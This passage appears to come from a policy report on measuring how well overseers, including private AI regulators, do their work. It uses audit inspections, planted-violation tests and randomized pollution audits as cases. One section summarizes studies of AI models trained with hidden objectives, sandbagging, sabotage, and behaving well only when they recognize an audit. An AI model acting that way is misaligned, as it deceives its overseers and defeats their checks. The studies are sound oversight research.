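If the PCAOB published separate rates for complicated and simple audits, anyone could correct for the mix of inspected audits by weighting each rate by that type's share of all the firm's audits. For either firm, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% gives the true 16%. This works only if inspectors choose at random within each group. If they pick the worst-looking complicated audits, the corrected figure will still be too high.

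Random selection would solve the problem, but 12 random audits a year are too few to grade a firm. A firm with a true deficiency rate of 16% would have no deficient audits in such a sample in about 12% of years. Pooling several years helps a little. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 21 of the 138 Deloitte audits they had chosen for risk (15%) and in three of the other 45 (7%). We would expect this difference if risky audits are worse, but with so few cases it could also be due to chance.

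Targeting risky audits still makes sense for an inspectorate that wants to find and fix bad ones. A government that also wanted to rank private AI regulators would need to fund a second, larger random sample.

### Do deficiencies predict wrong accounts?

When a company discovers a serious error in its published accounts, it restates them. Restatements are much more common than nuclear accidents, so researchers can test whether audit inspection deficiencies are correlated with restatements.

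Aobdia obtained confidential PCAOB data on 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27% were deficient. After controlling for other factors, an audit was about 11 percentage points more likely to be deficient if the company restated the accounts. The link remained after a statistical correction for how the PCAOB picks audits.

Although the 11-point gap is substantial, a deficient audit doesn't strongly predict that a particular company will restate its accounts. If companies restate 5% of audited accounts overall, Aobdia's figures imply that they restate roughly 7% after a deficient audit and 4% after a clean one. Restatements and the other public measures Aobdia tested, such as unusual accounting adjustments, together explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in which audits were deficient.

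Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* compared 15 academic measures of audit quality with the results of PCAOB inspections and audit firms' internal inspections. Only three measures matched both: restatements, audit fees, and how often companies narrowly avoided reporting a loss. Five matched neither.

A licensing decision needs a measure that predicts failures across a whole firm. Constance, Lennox and Li (2025), in *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and future financial reporting quality*, found that firms with more deficiencies had more misstatements among all their clients after the PCAOB issued its report. For the Big Four, however, the only type of deficiency that predicted misstatements was the auditor's failure to understand how the client did its accounting. Among other firms, inadequate testing and poor assessment of whether a client could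 stay in business also predicted them.

The headline rate counts all these types equally, so a Big Four firm could halve its rate by eliminating deficiencies that don't predict misstatements. A government could give more weight to the type that does, but each firm had only three to eight deficient audits in 2025, so the weighted rate would depend on very few cases.

The audit industry argues that the rate makes auditing look much worse than it is. *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (Teitelbaum, 2024), written for an industry group, counted 4,668 inspected audits at the largest firms from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors found 1,451 of them deficient (31%), but only 37 (0.8% of those inspected) led to a "Big R" restatement, in which a company tells investors to stop relying on its earlier accounts. Restatements of all kinds fell from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022. *The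 State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that material misstatements had been rare since 2007 and were becoming rarer. It estimated the market value lost around such restatements at about 0.025% of the market's value a year.

Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, replied that a company restates its accounts only if somebody finds the error. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chair Williams criticizes restatements as indicator of audit quality*, bad audits may leave errors in place for years, until the company hires a new auditor who notices them.

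Williams's point seriously weakens Teitelbaum's claim that inspections confirm the auditor's opinion 99% of the time. Inspectors cannot see a company's books, so the absence of a restatement does not mean they have confirmed its accounts. But undiscovered errors would have to be extremely common to close the gap between 31% and 0.8%. It seems more likely that most companies get their accounts roughly right even when the auditor hasn't checked them properly. Because an auditor is a safeguard, its checks can be deficient for a long time before a company makes an error they should have caught. Measuring how many errors auditors miss would require testing them on accounts with errors the tester already knew about.

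There is better evidence that inspections change auditors' behaviour. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of companies' financial controls, auditors issued more adverse opinions on those controls and charged higher fees. The clients who received adverse opinions did have weak controls, so the auditors had not simply become more cautious. Clients seem to care less about the reports, since earlier research found little sign that US companies leave an auditor after a bad one.

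### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better results a priority and in 2015 hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect the firm for the PCAOB. He brought the confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021) includes Sweet's testimony that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

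The 2015 list was of limited use to KPMG because the firm had already locked nearly all the working papers. In March 2016, a PCAOB employee read 13 names from the new list by phone to a former colleague, then at KPMG. The firm had issued its opinions on these companies, but the rules gave auditors 45 days to assemble their files. KPMG staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list again and suggested revisions. To hide the reason, a partner told colleagues the work was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

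It worked so well that inspectors, who had often criticized how KPMG audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, had no comments on the subject in 2016. They singled out two of the banks' audits as good enough that the PCAOB wanted to learn from them. Thomas Whittle, the partner in charge of quality measurement, worried that deficiencies would return the next year if the firm could not get the list again.

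KPMG got the 2017 list, but a partner who learned that her audit was on it became suspicious, and her concerns reached the firm's management. KPMG reported the matter to the PCAOB, which inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace those the firm had known about. Six of the ten audits had deficiencies in how KPMG tested loan losses.

The replacement inspections allowed an unplanned comparison between audits from the same firm and year, because the firm had advance warning of some inspections but not others. All six failures were among the ten replacements rather than the seven revised audits. If both groups had been equally likely to fail, the chance of this would be only about 2%. The difference probably came from the revised paperwork, although the PCAOB may also have picked riskier banks the second time.

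KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and admitted the facts in a settlement covering its illicit use of PCAOB data and its auditors' cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Some auditors had lowered the pass mark and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. Courts later threw out the criminal convictions related to the PCAOB data after prosecutors conceded that they had not shown the confidential information to be "property", as the charges required, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

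Firms can also prepare for inspections legally. KPMG trained audit teams to give inspectors the "best first answer", because its national office believed good answers made a deficiency less likely. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied large firms' internal inspections, which are often predictable. Audit teams concentrated their effort on the audits that would be inspected, and the extra work made a good rating more likely.

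A rating based on a sample is trustworthy only if nobody can guess what will be sampled. A private AI regulator that knew which of its model reviews a government would recheck could improve those files and leave the rest alone. Locking the files early would help, and KPMG now does so within two business days of issuing a report. Restricting inspectors from joining the firms they inspect would also help, though it could make it harder to recruit people who understand the work.

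### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB has changed considerably since the start of 2025. The House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. Williams was forced out in July 2025, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and halved the penalties to about $17.6 million.

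The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans in June 2026 to revamp its inspections, and in July the board named 12 people to an Inspections Modernization Council. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board was planning in August to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In September the board eased its quality control standard for audit firms. Logothetis also wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms by early 2027. Inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025.

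The PCAOB published the 2025 results for the six largest firms in August 2026, more than four months later in the year than the previous set. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post calculates that a fall as large as the Big Four's would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, but the actual rate was 8%. The post suggests that the new board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Firms can challenge a draft report, and the four final reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

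Some evidence suggests that audits really did improve. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that George Botic, acting chair during the 2025 inspections, said at the time that he was certain deficiency rates would fall again, though he could not yet say by how much. He said this before the new members arrived in February 2026. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In each of the three years, the PCAOB chose about 75% of the Deloitte audits it inspected on the basis of risk, so at Deloitte, at least, it did not switch to safer audits. Part of the fall therefore probably reflects better audits, but a more lenient PCAOB could have produced the rest.

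The public cannot settle the matter because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret. Congress could order an independent recheck to settle it. If the true rate was 17%, about 24 of the 236 Big Four audits that passed should have failed, and a second team that examined 40 of the 236 at random would find about four of those 24.

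## Testing overseers with planted violations

When a second team rechecks an audit, it finds only the mistakes it is able to spot. This matters less if the auditor took physical readings that somebody can repeat, as researchers did with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In other fields, a tester can plant violations and so know in advance how many there are to find. The tester might apply for a licence in the name of a company that doesn't exist, or carry a fake bomb to an airport checkpoint, and then count how often the overseer notices:

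detection rate = planted violations found / planted violations presented

A government can measure an overseer's detection rate for planted violations without waiting for an accident. The result depends much more on the overseer than on how safe the industry is, which removes most of the attribution problem. An overseer can lower its count of near-misses by looking less hard, but it can't improve its detection rate that way.

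The detection rate also helps to estimate how many real flaws an overseer missed. If it catches 75% of planted flaws and finds 30 real ones in a year, there were probably about 40 real ones, and it missed 10. That estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. The tester also has to include clean cases and count false alarms, because an overseer that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

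### How many tests are enough

If an overseer finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%. Given that range, the overseer in the example above could have missed anywhere from 3 to 29 real flaws.

Comparing two overseers takes more tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tests each one needs is about:

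n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true detection rates and p̄ is their average. Telling a detector that catches 90% of violations from one that catches 70% takes about 62 tests of each, and telling 90% from 80% takes about 199 tests of each. Checking a single 90% detector against a fixed pass mark of 70% takes about 34 tests.

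A government would need 330 years without a catastrophe to be confident it had licensed a strong regulator, so running 62 tests is far more practical. But 62 is still a lot for a private AI regulator that reviews perhaps 20 models a year, because the planted models would outnumber the real ones. The government could spread the tests over several years or plant several flaws in each model, although flaws in the same model are not fully independent tests.

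### Bogus appliances and the Energy Star label

Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the program and relied mostly on manufacturers' own reports of how much energy their products used. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, gave them websites, cell phones and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 imaginary products.

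Energy Star accepted all four companies as partners within two weeks. It certified 15 of the products, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It caught 2 of the 17 products it ruled on, or 12%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 36%.

One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had checked its energy figures, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description. A dehumidifier's figures were 20% better than any certified rival's. Staff questioned these figures but accepted an email from the bogus company confirming them.

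Both rejections happened because the programme required confirmation from outside the company. The manufacturer of a ventilating fan said a designated laboratory had tested it, but staff found that the laboratory had not. Staff rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from an approved laboratory. They approved an air cleaner after asking whether it met an outside laboratory's safety standard, but they never checked with the laboratory. The test therefore showed which check worked as well as how often the programme failed.

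The 12% covers only the checks before certification. Officials pointed out that they also tested some products already on sale and that competitors reported one another, and GAO tested neither safeguard.

The agencies had begun planning in December 2009 for independent laboratories to test most types of product before certification. After GAO's report, they made approval harder to obtain, according to Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, and overhauled enforcement, according to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. Independent testing addresses the main fault GAO found, but measuring how much the detection rate improved would require submitting a second round of bogus products.

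### Fictitious companies and radioactive material

GAO has tested controls on radioactive material three times. Hospitals and builders use such material routinely, but terrorists could put it in a "dirty bomb". The NRC licenses companies to own it, as do the states to which the NRC has transferred some of its authority. The IAEA ranks quantities in five categories, the first three of which are dangerous. GAO concentrated on category 3, which has looser controls than the first two.

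| Period of test | What GAO attempted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Licence applications from two fictitious companies | 1 of 2 |
| 2015 | Licence applications from three fictitious companies with empty rented premises | 2 of 3 |
| 2020–2022 | Three orders for material, using forged licences | 1 of 3 |

In the first round, the NRC mailed a licence to GAO's fake company four weeks after it applied. Investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, *Nuclear Security*, Senate testimony, 2007). GAO withdrew its other application, to a state regulator, when the examiner said she would visit the company's office, which did not exist.

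The NRC suspended this kind of licensing until it decided on corrections. It announced that every new applicant would get a visit or have to attend a meeting (NRC, 2007). It also disputed the danger, arguing that a bomb made from these devices would expose people to about as much radiation as a CAT scan.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that those visits stopped two of the three companies in the next round. An official visited the third company's empty premises and accepted the investigators' assurances. GAO obtained a licence and lined up several category 3 purchases that together amounted to category 2. The NRC wrote to 37 states about the importance of checks before licensing and gave officials more training, according to its *Response to Requests for Information*. In 2019 it updated its guidance to require visits to all unknown applicants.

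For the third round, GAO forged licences from images it found online. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two vendors sold GAO material and that GAO refused delivery when the shipments arrived. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because somebody identified the licence as fraudulent.

Checks on applicants probably improved between the first two rounds. The samples are far too small for the change from one in two to two in three to prove it, but site visits did stop applicants who would have seemed legitimate on paper. The third round tested vendors instead of licensing officials, so its result doesn't show whether the trend continued.

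Forged licences, however, remain a problem. The first test exposed the weakness in 2007. NRC staff drafted a rule requiring vendors to verify category 3 licences with a regulator, but the commissioners split two to two on it in March 2024. Two years later, GAO still listed its recommendation as open. The NRC expects to finish its work on harder-to-forge documents in early 2027.

### Weapons and fake explosives at airports

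In 2015, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry weapons and fake explosives through Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team*. Screeners caught about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%. John Roth, the department's inspector general, said the auditors had no specialized training. He also told Congress that tests of certain systems had found no improvement after 115 audits in eleven years and billions of dollars of spending.

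The TSA's own covert tests had already produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. But the 2015 results, which leaked, prompted a larger response than earlier audits had. Roth (2016) testified that the department and the TSA began making changes well before his office finished its audit. Retraining and other reforms contributed to longer queues in early 2016.

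The public can't easily tell whether screeners now catch more, because the government keeps the detection rate secret. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), an unclassified summary of a later round of tests, reports vulnerabilities in screeners' performance and in their equipment but doesn't give the rate. The government has a good reason for this secrecy, since an attacker could use the rate.

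In the most recent round, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, which kept even the TSA's leaders from seeing it, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, testified that the TSA had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026, the current inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that he had received no evidence of this, and the recommendations remained open.

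### Blind audits of AI models

The closest equivalent in AI is a blind auditing exercise, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw or objective and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This result is encouraging, but the 95% interval for three out of four is 19% to 99%, and the exercise couldn't measure false positives because it didn't include a model without a hidden objective.

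*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, also included innocent models. Auditors received five models, two of which were "sandbagging", or concealing how capable they were during tests. After up to 160 hours of combined work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. When they were also allowed to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

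Anthropic had a much better result in January 2026, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits had two hours to assess five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. He classified all five correctly, which he had a 1 in 32 chance of doing by guessing. An automated auditor working alone had found only one of the three saboteurs, because it lost the evidence when summarizing thousands of conversations.

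The difference between the British and American results probably comes more from the models than from the auditors. Anthropic had not trained its saboteur models to hide, while the British team that prepared the models was trying to defeat the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by planting the same 14 behaviours in models trained in different ways. Averaged across the tools it tried, an AI auditor found the behaviour 51% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest. Overall, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool.

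A detection rate therefore depends as much on the planted flaws as on the overseer. To compare two private regulators fairly, a government would have to give them flaws that are equally hard to find. It would also need a stricter definition of success than the one in that study, where the AI auditor could make ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on research instead of models. An expert carried out 10 safety experiments honestly and produced another 12 versions with deliberate flaws that would mislead a reader. Twenty-five human auditors with AI assistance completed 104 audits of these records, spending up to 90 minutes on each.

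The auditors did little better than chance at telling flawed records from honest ones. Given one of each, they would have been more suspicious of the flawed one about 59% of the time. They fully identified 17% of the flaws, and for nearly half of the 33 flaws, no auditor who saw the record identified the problem even partially. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the flaws without running any experiments, although the sample is small enough that chance could explain its advantage.

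False alarms would make these auditors even less useful in practice. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of real research records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the records that the human auditors flagged would actually be sabotaged. An overseer might be able to tolerate that many false alarms if second checks were quick, but not if each check delayed a developer's work by weeks.

Auditors find more when their results are combined. Taking the better of two human audits for each flaw raised the average score from 22% to 34%, with half credit for partial answers. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single AI agent solved the exercise from Marks and colleagues 13% of the time, while many agents pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time. A government that licensed several private regulators might learn more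 by having two of them examine the same model than by relying on whichever one scored best.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

Planted flaws could be easier to find than real ones. Training a model to have one specific bad behaviour changes a small part of it, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, and an auditor may notice that more readily than a problem that developed gradually. Planted flaws can also be stranger than real ones. One of GAO's investigators told Graham that they started with ordinary appliances and moved on to odder ones when those passed. The alarm clock was good publicity, but it is weak evidence of how well the programme would catch a refrigerator that uses 15% more power than its maker claims.

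Officials who fail a test tend to argue that it was too hard. John Pistole, who ran the TSA in 2013, called its testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly which procedures to evade, according to Good Morning America. An independent panel similarly found that GAO had known every check the NRC would make on its application (*Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials*, Government Executive, 2008). Neither argument is very reassuring, because GAO had learned of the checks from the NRC's public guidance, which a terrorist could also have read, and the auditors who beat the TSA in 2015 were not specialists.

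An overseer that catches 75% of planted flaws may catch more or less than 75% of real ones. The ranking of overseers is more reliable than their scores, provided that they all face the same flaws and none has practised on that type. Even then, the test covers only flaws the tester thought of. Before 2002, a tester at Davis-Besse might well have planted a faulty valve or a false record, but probably not a hole in the reactor lid.

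A competent private regulator may also score low because it has too little access to the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the most promising ways to detect sandbagging require deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The government should therefore test the regulator with the access it has in its normal work, and consider whether limited access explains a low score.

### Keeping the tests secret

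An overseer that recognizes a test can take extra care with it. Energy Star dealt with thousands of manufacturers, so four new ones did not stand out. There are so few leading AI developers that a model from an unknown company would attract attention. A government would probably need an established developer to submit the doctored model under the developer's own name. That developer would know about the test, and if it liked having a lenient regulator, it would have a reason to warn the regulator. KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists shows how valuable advance notice can be.

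AI models may also recognize tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily simulated audit conversations could pass for real use. Their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real instructions, tools and code. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the audit, an overseer could do everything correctly and still miss the flaw.

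Human auditors also can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, as Bricken and colleagues point out, so a government would need a constant supply of new planted flaws. AI auditors can start afresh each time, making it practical to run the hundreds of trials needed for good statistics. But running one flaw 100 times measures how consistently an agent finds that flaw, and reveals little about whether it would find another. A private regulator could also tune its agents to any flaws the government had published.

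The tester needs to be independent too. The TSA tested its own screeners, and the Council on Foreign Relations article objects that testers should not answer to the organization they are testing. Anthropic designed, ran and graded the exercise in which its own auditor scored five out of five. The exercise is still informative, and the company published its automated auditor's failures along with the success, but a government could not accept a private regulator's grade of itself.

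### From detection to repair

Planted violations do not measure whether anyone fixes the weaknesses they expose. GAO's *Aviation Security* credits the TSA with improving its covert tests after 2015, but also found that the agency had made only limited efforts to correct the vulnerabilities they revealed. The NRC is a clearer example, because GAO demonstrated the problem of forged licences twice, 15 years apart, and the NRC's work on it is unfinished.

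A government could continue each test after a private AI regulator reports the planted flaw. The tester would record whether the regulator told the developer, withheld approval, and checked the repair before approving the system. The developer, who would know about the test, could offer a superficial repair, or complain about the delay and threaten to hire another regulator. This would test whether the regulator can withstand pressure from a paying client, which is hard to measure with a detection rate or a visit from foreign peers.

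## Gujarat's audit experiment and the regulator's own contribution

A private regulator can catch every planted flaw and still make little difference to safety, because its clients might have fixed the real flaws anyway. If precursors fall at the AI developers it oversees, the cause may be the regulator, extra safety staff, better models across the industry, or less effort to find precursors. An experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, in western India, separated causes of this kind.

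### The experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. The board could bar dishonest auditors, but it mostly treated the reports as a formality because it did not believe them.

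In 2009 the researchers and the board took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
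- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

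| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Readings reported as over the limit | 17% | 32% |
| Readings actually within the limit after the experiment | 57% | 60% |
| Average actual pollution after the experiment | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old system, auditors often made up figures just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The new system cut false reports by about four-fifths, and the plants then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction in pollution at 28%.

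Reported violations nearly doubled while real pollution fell, so a government counting violations would have misjudged the reform and rated the better auditors as worse. The share of readings within the limit would also have been little help, because its rise could easily have been chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution substantially but often stayed over the limit.

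Those plants had the most to lose from honest reports. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports from a private AI regulator would probably have little effect if nobody penalized developers for what the reports revealed.

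The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in pollution runs from about 0.02 to 0.4 standard deviations, and nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. Much of it also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

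### What random assignment can and cannot separate

Plants were assigned to the new audit system at random, so both groups should have had much the same mix of careful and careless managers. They also shared the same economy, technology and Pollution Control Board, so any general improvement in the industry would have shown up in both. Less checking by the auditors could not explain the result, because the final measurements did not come from them. The difference between the groups was therefore the effect of the new audit system, including whatever the plants did in response to it.

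Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the new system therefore does not explain the change in reporting.

The experiment had too few plants to test each of the four parts separately, so it could not show which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but only if nothing else changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures, and if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. This argument is plausible but untested, and a government that adopted only the random checks could not count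 on the same result.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new audit system as a whole and did not rank the auditors. In the second year, 27 audit firms shared the system's 233 plants, or about nine each. A government that licenses private regulators would want to know which ones to keep, and finding that out takes many more clients per regulator.

Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015, and software now assigns the auditors. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, it helped that courts already monitored pollution regulation and that industry and auditors agreed the old system did not work. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains that India's 2025 national rules also assign auditors at random. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was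 still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

AI auditing mostly resembles Gujarat's old system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is a company reviewing itself, and the highest is an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone else and has enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between because the audited company pays for them. Under California's SB 813, the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that publishing the terms of such audits may improve their quality, but that is a much smaller change than Gujarat's.

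Random assignment would also remove the choice of regulator that Hadfield and Clark's market depends on. A government could keep the market and still adopt the random checks by repeating a randomly chosen fifth of each private regulator's safety tests. Repeating a test should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, whereas a plant's wastewater changes from day to day.

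### Comparing changes without an experiment

Where developers choose their regulators, a government has to fall back on weaker methods. Each replaces random assignment with an assumption:

| Method | What it compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same developers before and after the regulator starts work | Nothing else affected safety in the meantime |
| Comparison of changes | The change at the regulator's clients and the change elsewhere | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
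| Prediction | The regulator's ratings and those that public data would predict | The data cover everything relevant about each developer |
| An outside reason for choosing | Developers pushed towards different regulators by something like a fee | The fee affects safety only through the choice of regulator |
| Rotation | The same developer under different regulators | The schedule ignores the developer's condition, and effects do not carry over |

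Suppose that precursors per million tasks fall from 10 to 6 at one regulator's clients and from 10 to 7 at all other developers. A before-and-after comparison credits the regulator with the whole fall of 4. Comparing the changes gives:

(10 − 6) − (10 − 7) = 1

Three of the four would probably have disappeared anyway, since they disappeared elsewhere too. The regulator caused at most one of the disappearances, and its clients may have caused that one themselves.

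If the other developers have private regulators too, the 1 measures how much better this regulator is than its rivals. Five equally excellent regulators would each score zero. A regulator whose methods everybody copied would also get too little credit. This might not matter to a government choosing among regulators, but it would matter to one deciding whether private regulation is worth having.

The comparison depends on what economists call parallel trends, the assumption that, without the regulator, its clients' average result would have changed as much as everyone else's. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that when people choose their own treatment and the choice could depend on anything, parallel trends is guaranteed only if everyone's results would have changed by the same amount without the treatment.

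Developers' choices could easily produce the 1 in the example:

- **A bad year.** Some developers normally have 9 precursors per million tasks. One year they have 10 by bad luck, and they change regulator. Progress across the industry then removes 3 everywhere, and their luck returns to normal. They go from 10 to 6 while the rest go from 10 to 7, and the new regulator has done nothing.
- **A planned improvement.** A developer that is about to double its safety team hires a strict regulator to advertise the fact. The extra staff remove the additional precursor.
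- **A lenient regulator.** The true rate falls to 7 everywhere, but one regulator finds only six of every seven precursors. Its clients report 6.

*Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) concludes that parallel trends will probably fail when decisions depend on past results, which includes the case of the bad year. A government could check whether the two groups had moved together in earlier years. This would help to expose a run of bad luck, but it would not reveal plans that a developer had not yet carried out.

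Researchers can sometimes measure this method's error by comparing its results with those of a real experiment. Ghanem and colleagues did so for a job-training programme and found a large error when they ignored differences between participants and non-participants. Adjusting for people's characteristics reduced the error. Such adjustments are feasible with thousands of workers, but with only a handful of developers there may be no close matches to compare.

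### Banks that choose their supervisors

US banks can choose their supervisor by opting for a national or a state charter, and most chartering authorities are funded by fees from the banks they supervise. Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that about a third of national banks rated 3 got a better rating at their next examination if they kept their charter, compared with about two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter.

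Banks that switched supervisors might have received better ratings because they were already improving. Rezende tested this using differences in supervisors' fees, which give a bank a reason to switch that has little to do with its safety, and still found that switching improved ratings. Banks that had switched were also more likely to fail than others with the same rating. Supervisors therefore seem to have competed for banks by rating them generously. A government that judged these supervisors by the ratings they gave their banks would have rewarded them for doing so.

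Rotation gives a cleaner comparison because the schedule does not depend on small changes in a bank's health. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have alternated at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the ratings they gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a rating almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks also tidied their accounts slightly before federal examiners arrived, so the real difference in strictness may be larger.

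Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that happened to have a stricter supervisor when it began were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed. But the stricter supervisors also closed failing banks about a year sooner, and those failures cost the deposit insurance fund less. Judging supervisors by the number of bank failures would have penalized the stricter ones for dealing with insolvent banks promptly. An AI regulator that forces a developer to withdraw a dangerous model could be penalized in the same way if a government counted withdrawals as failures.

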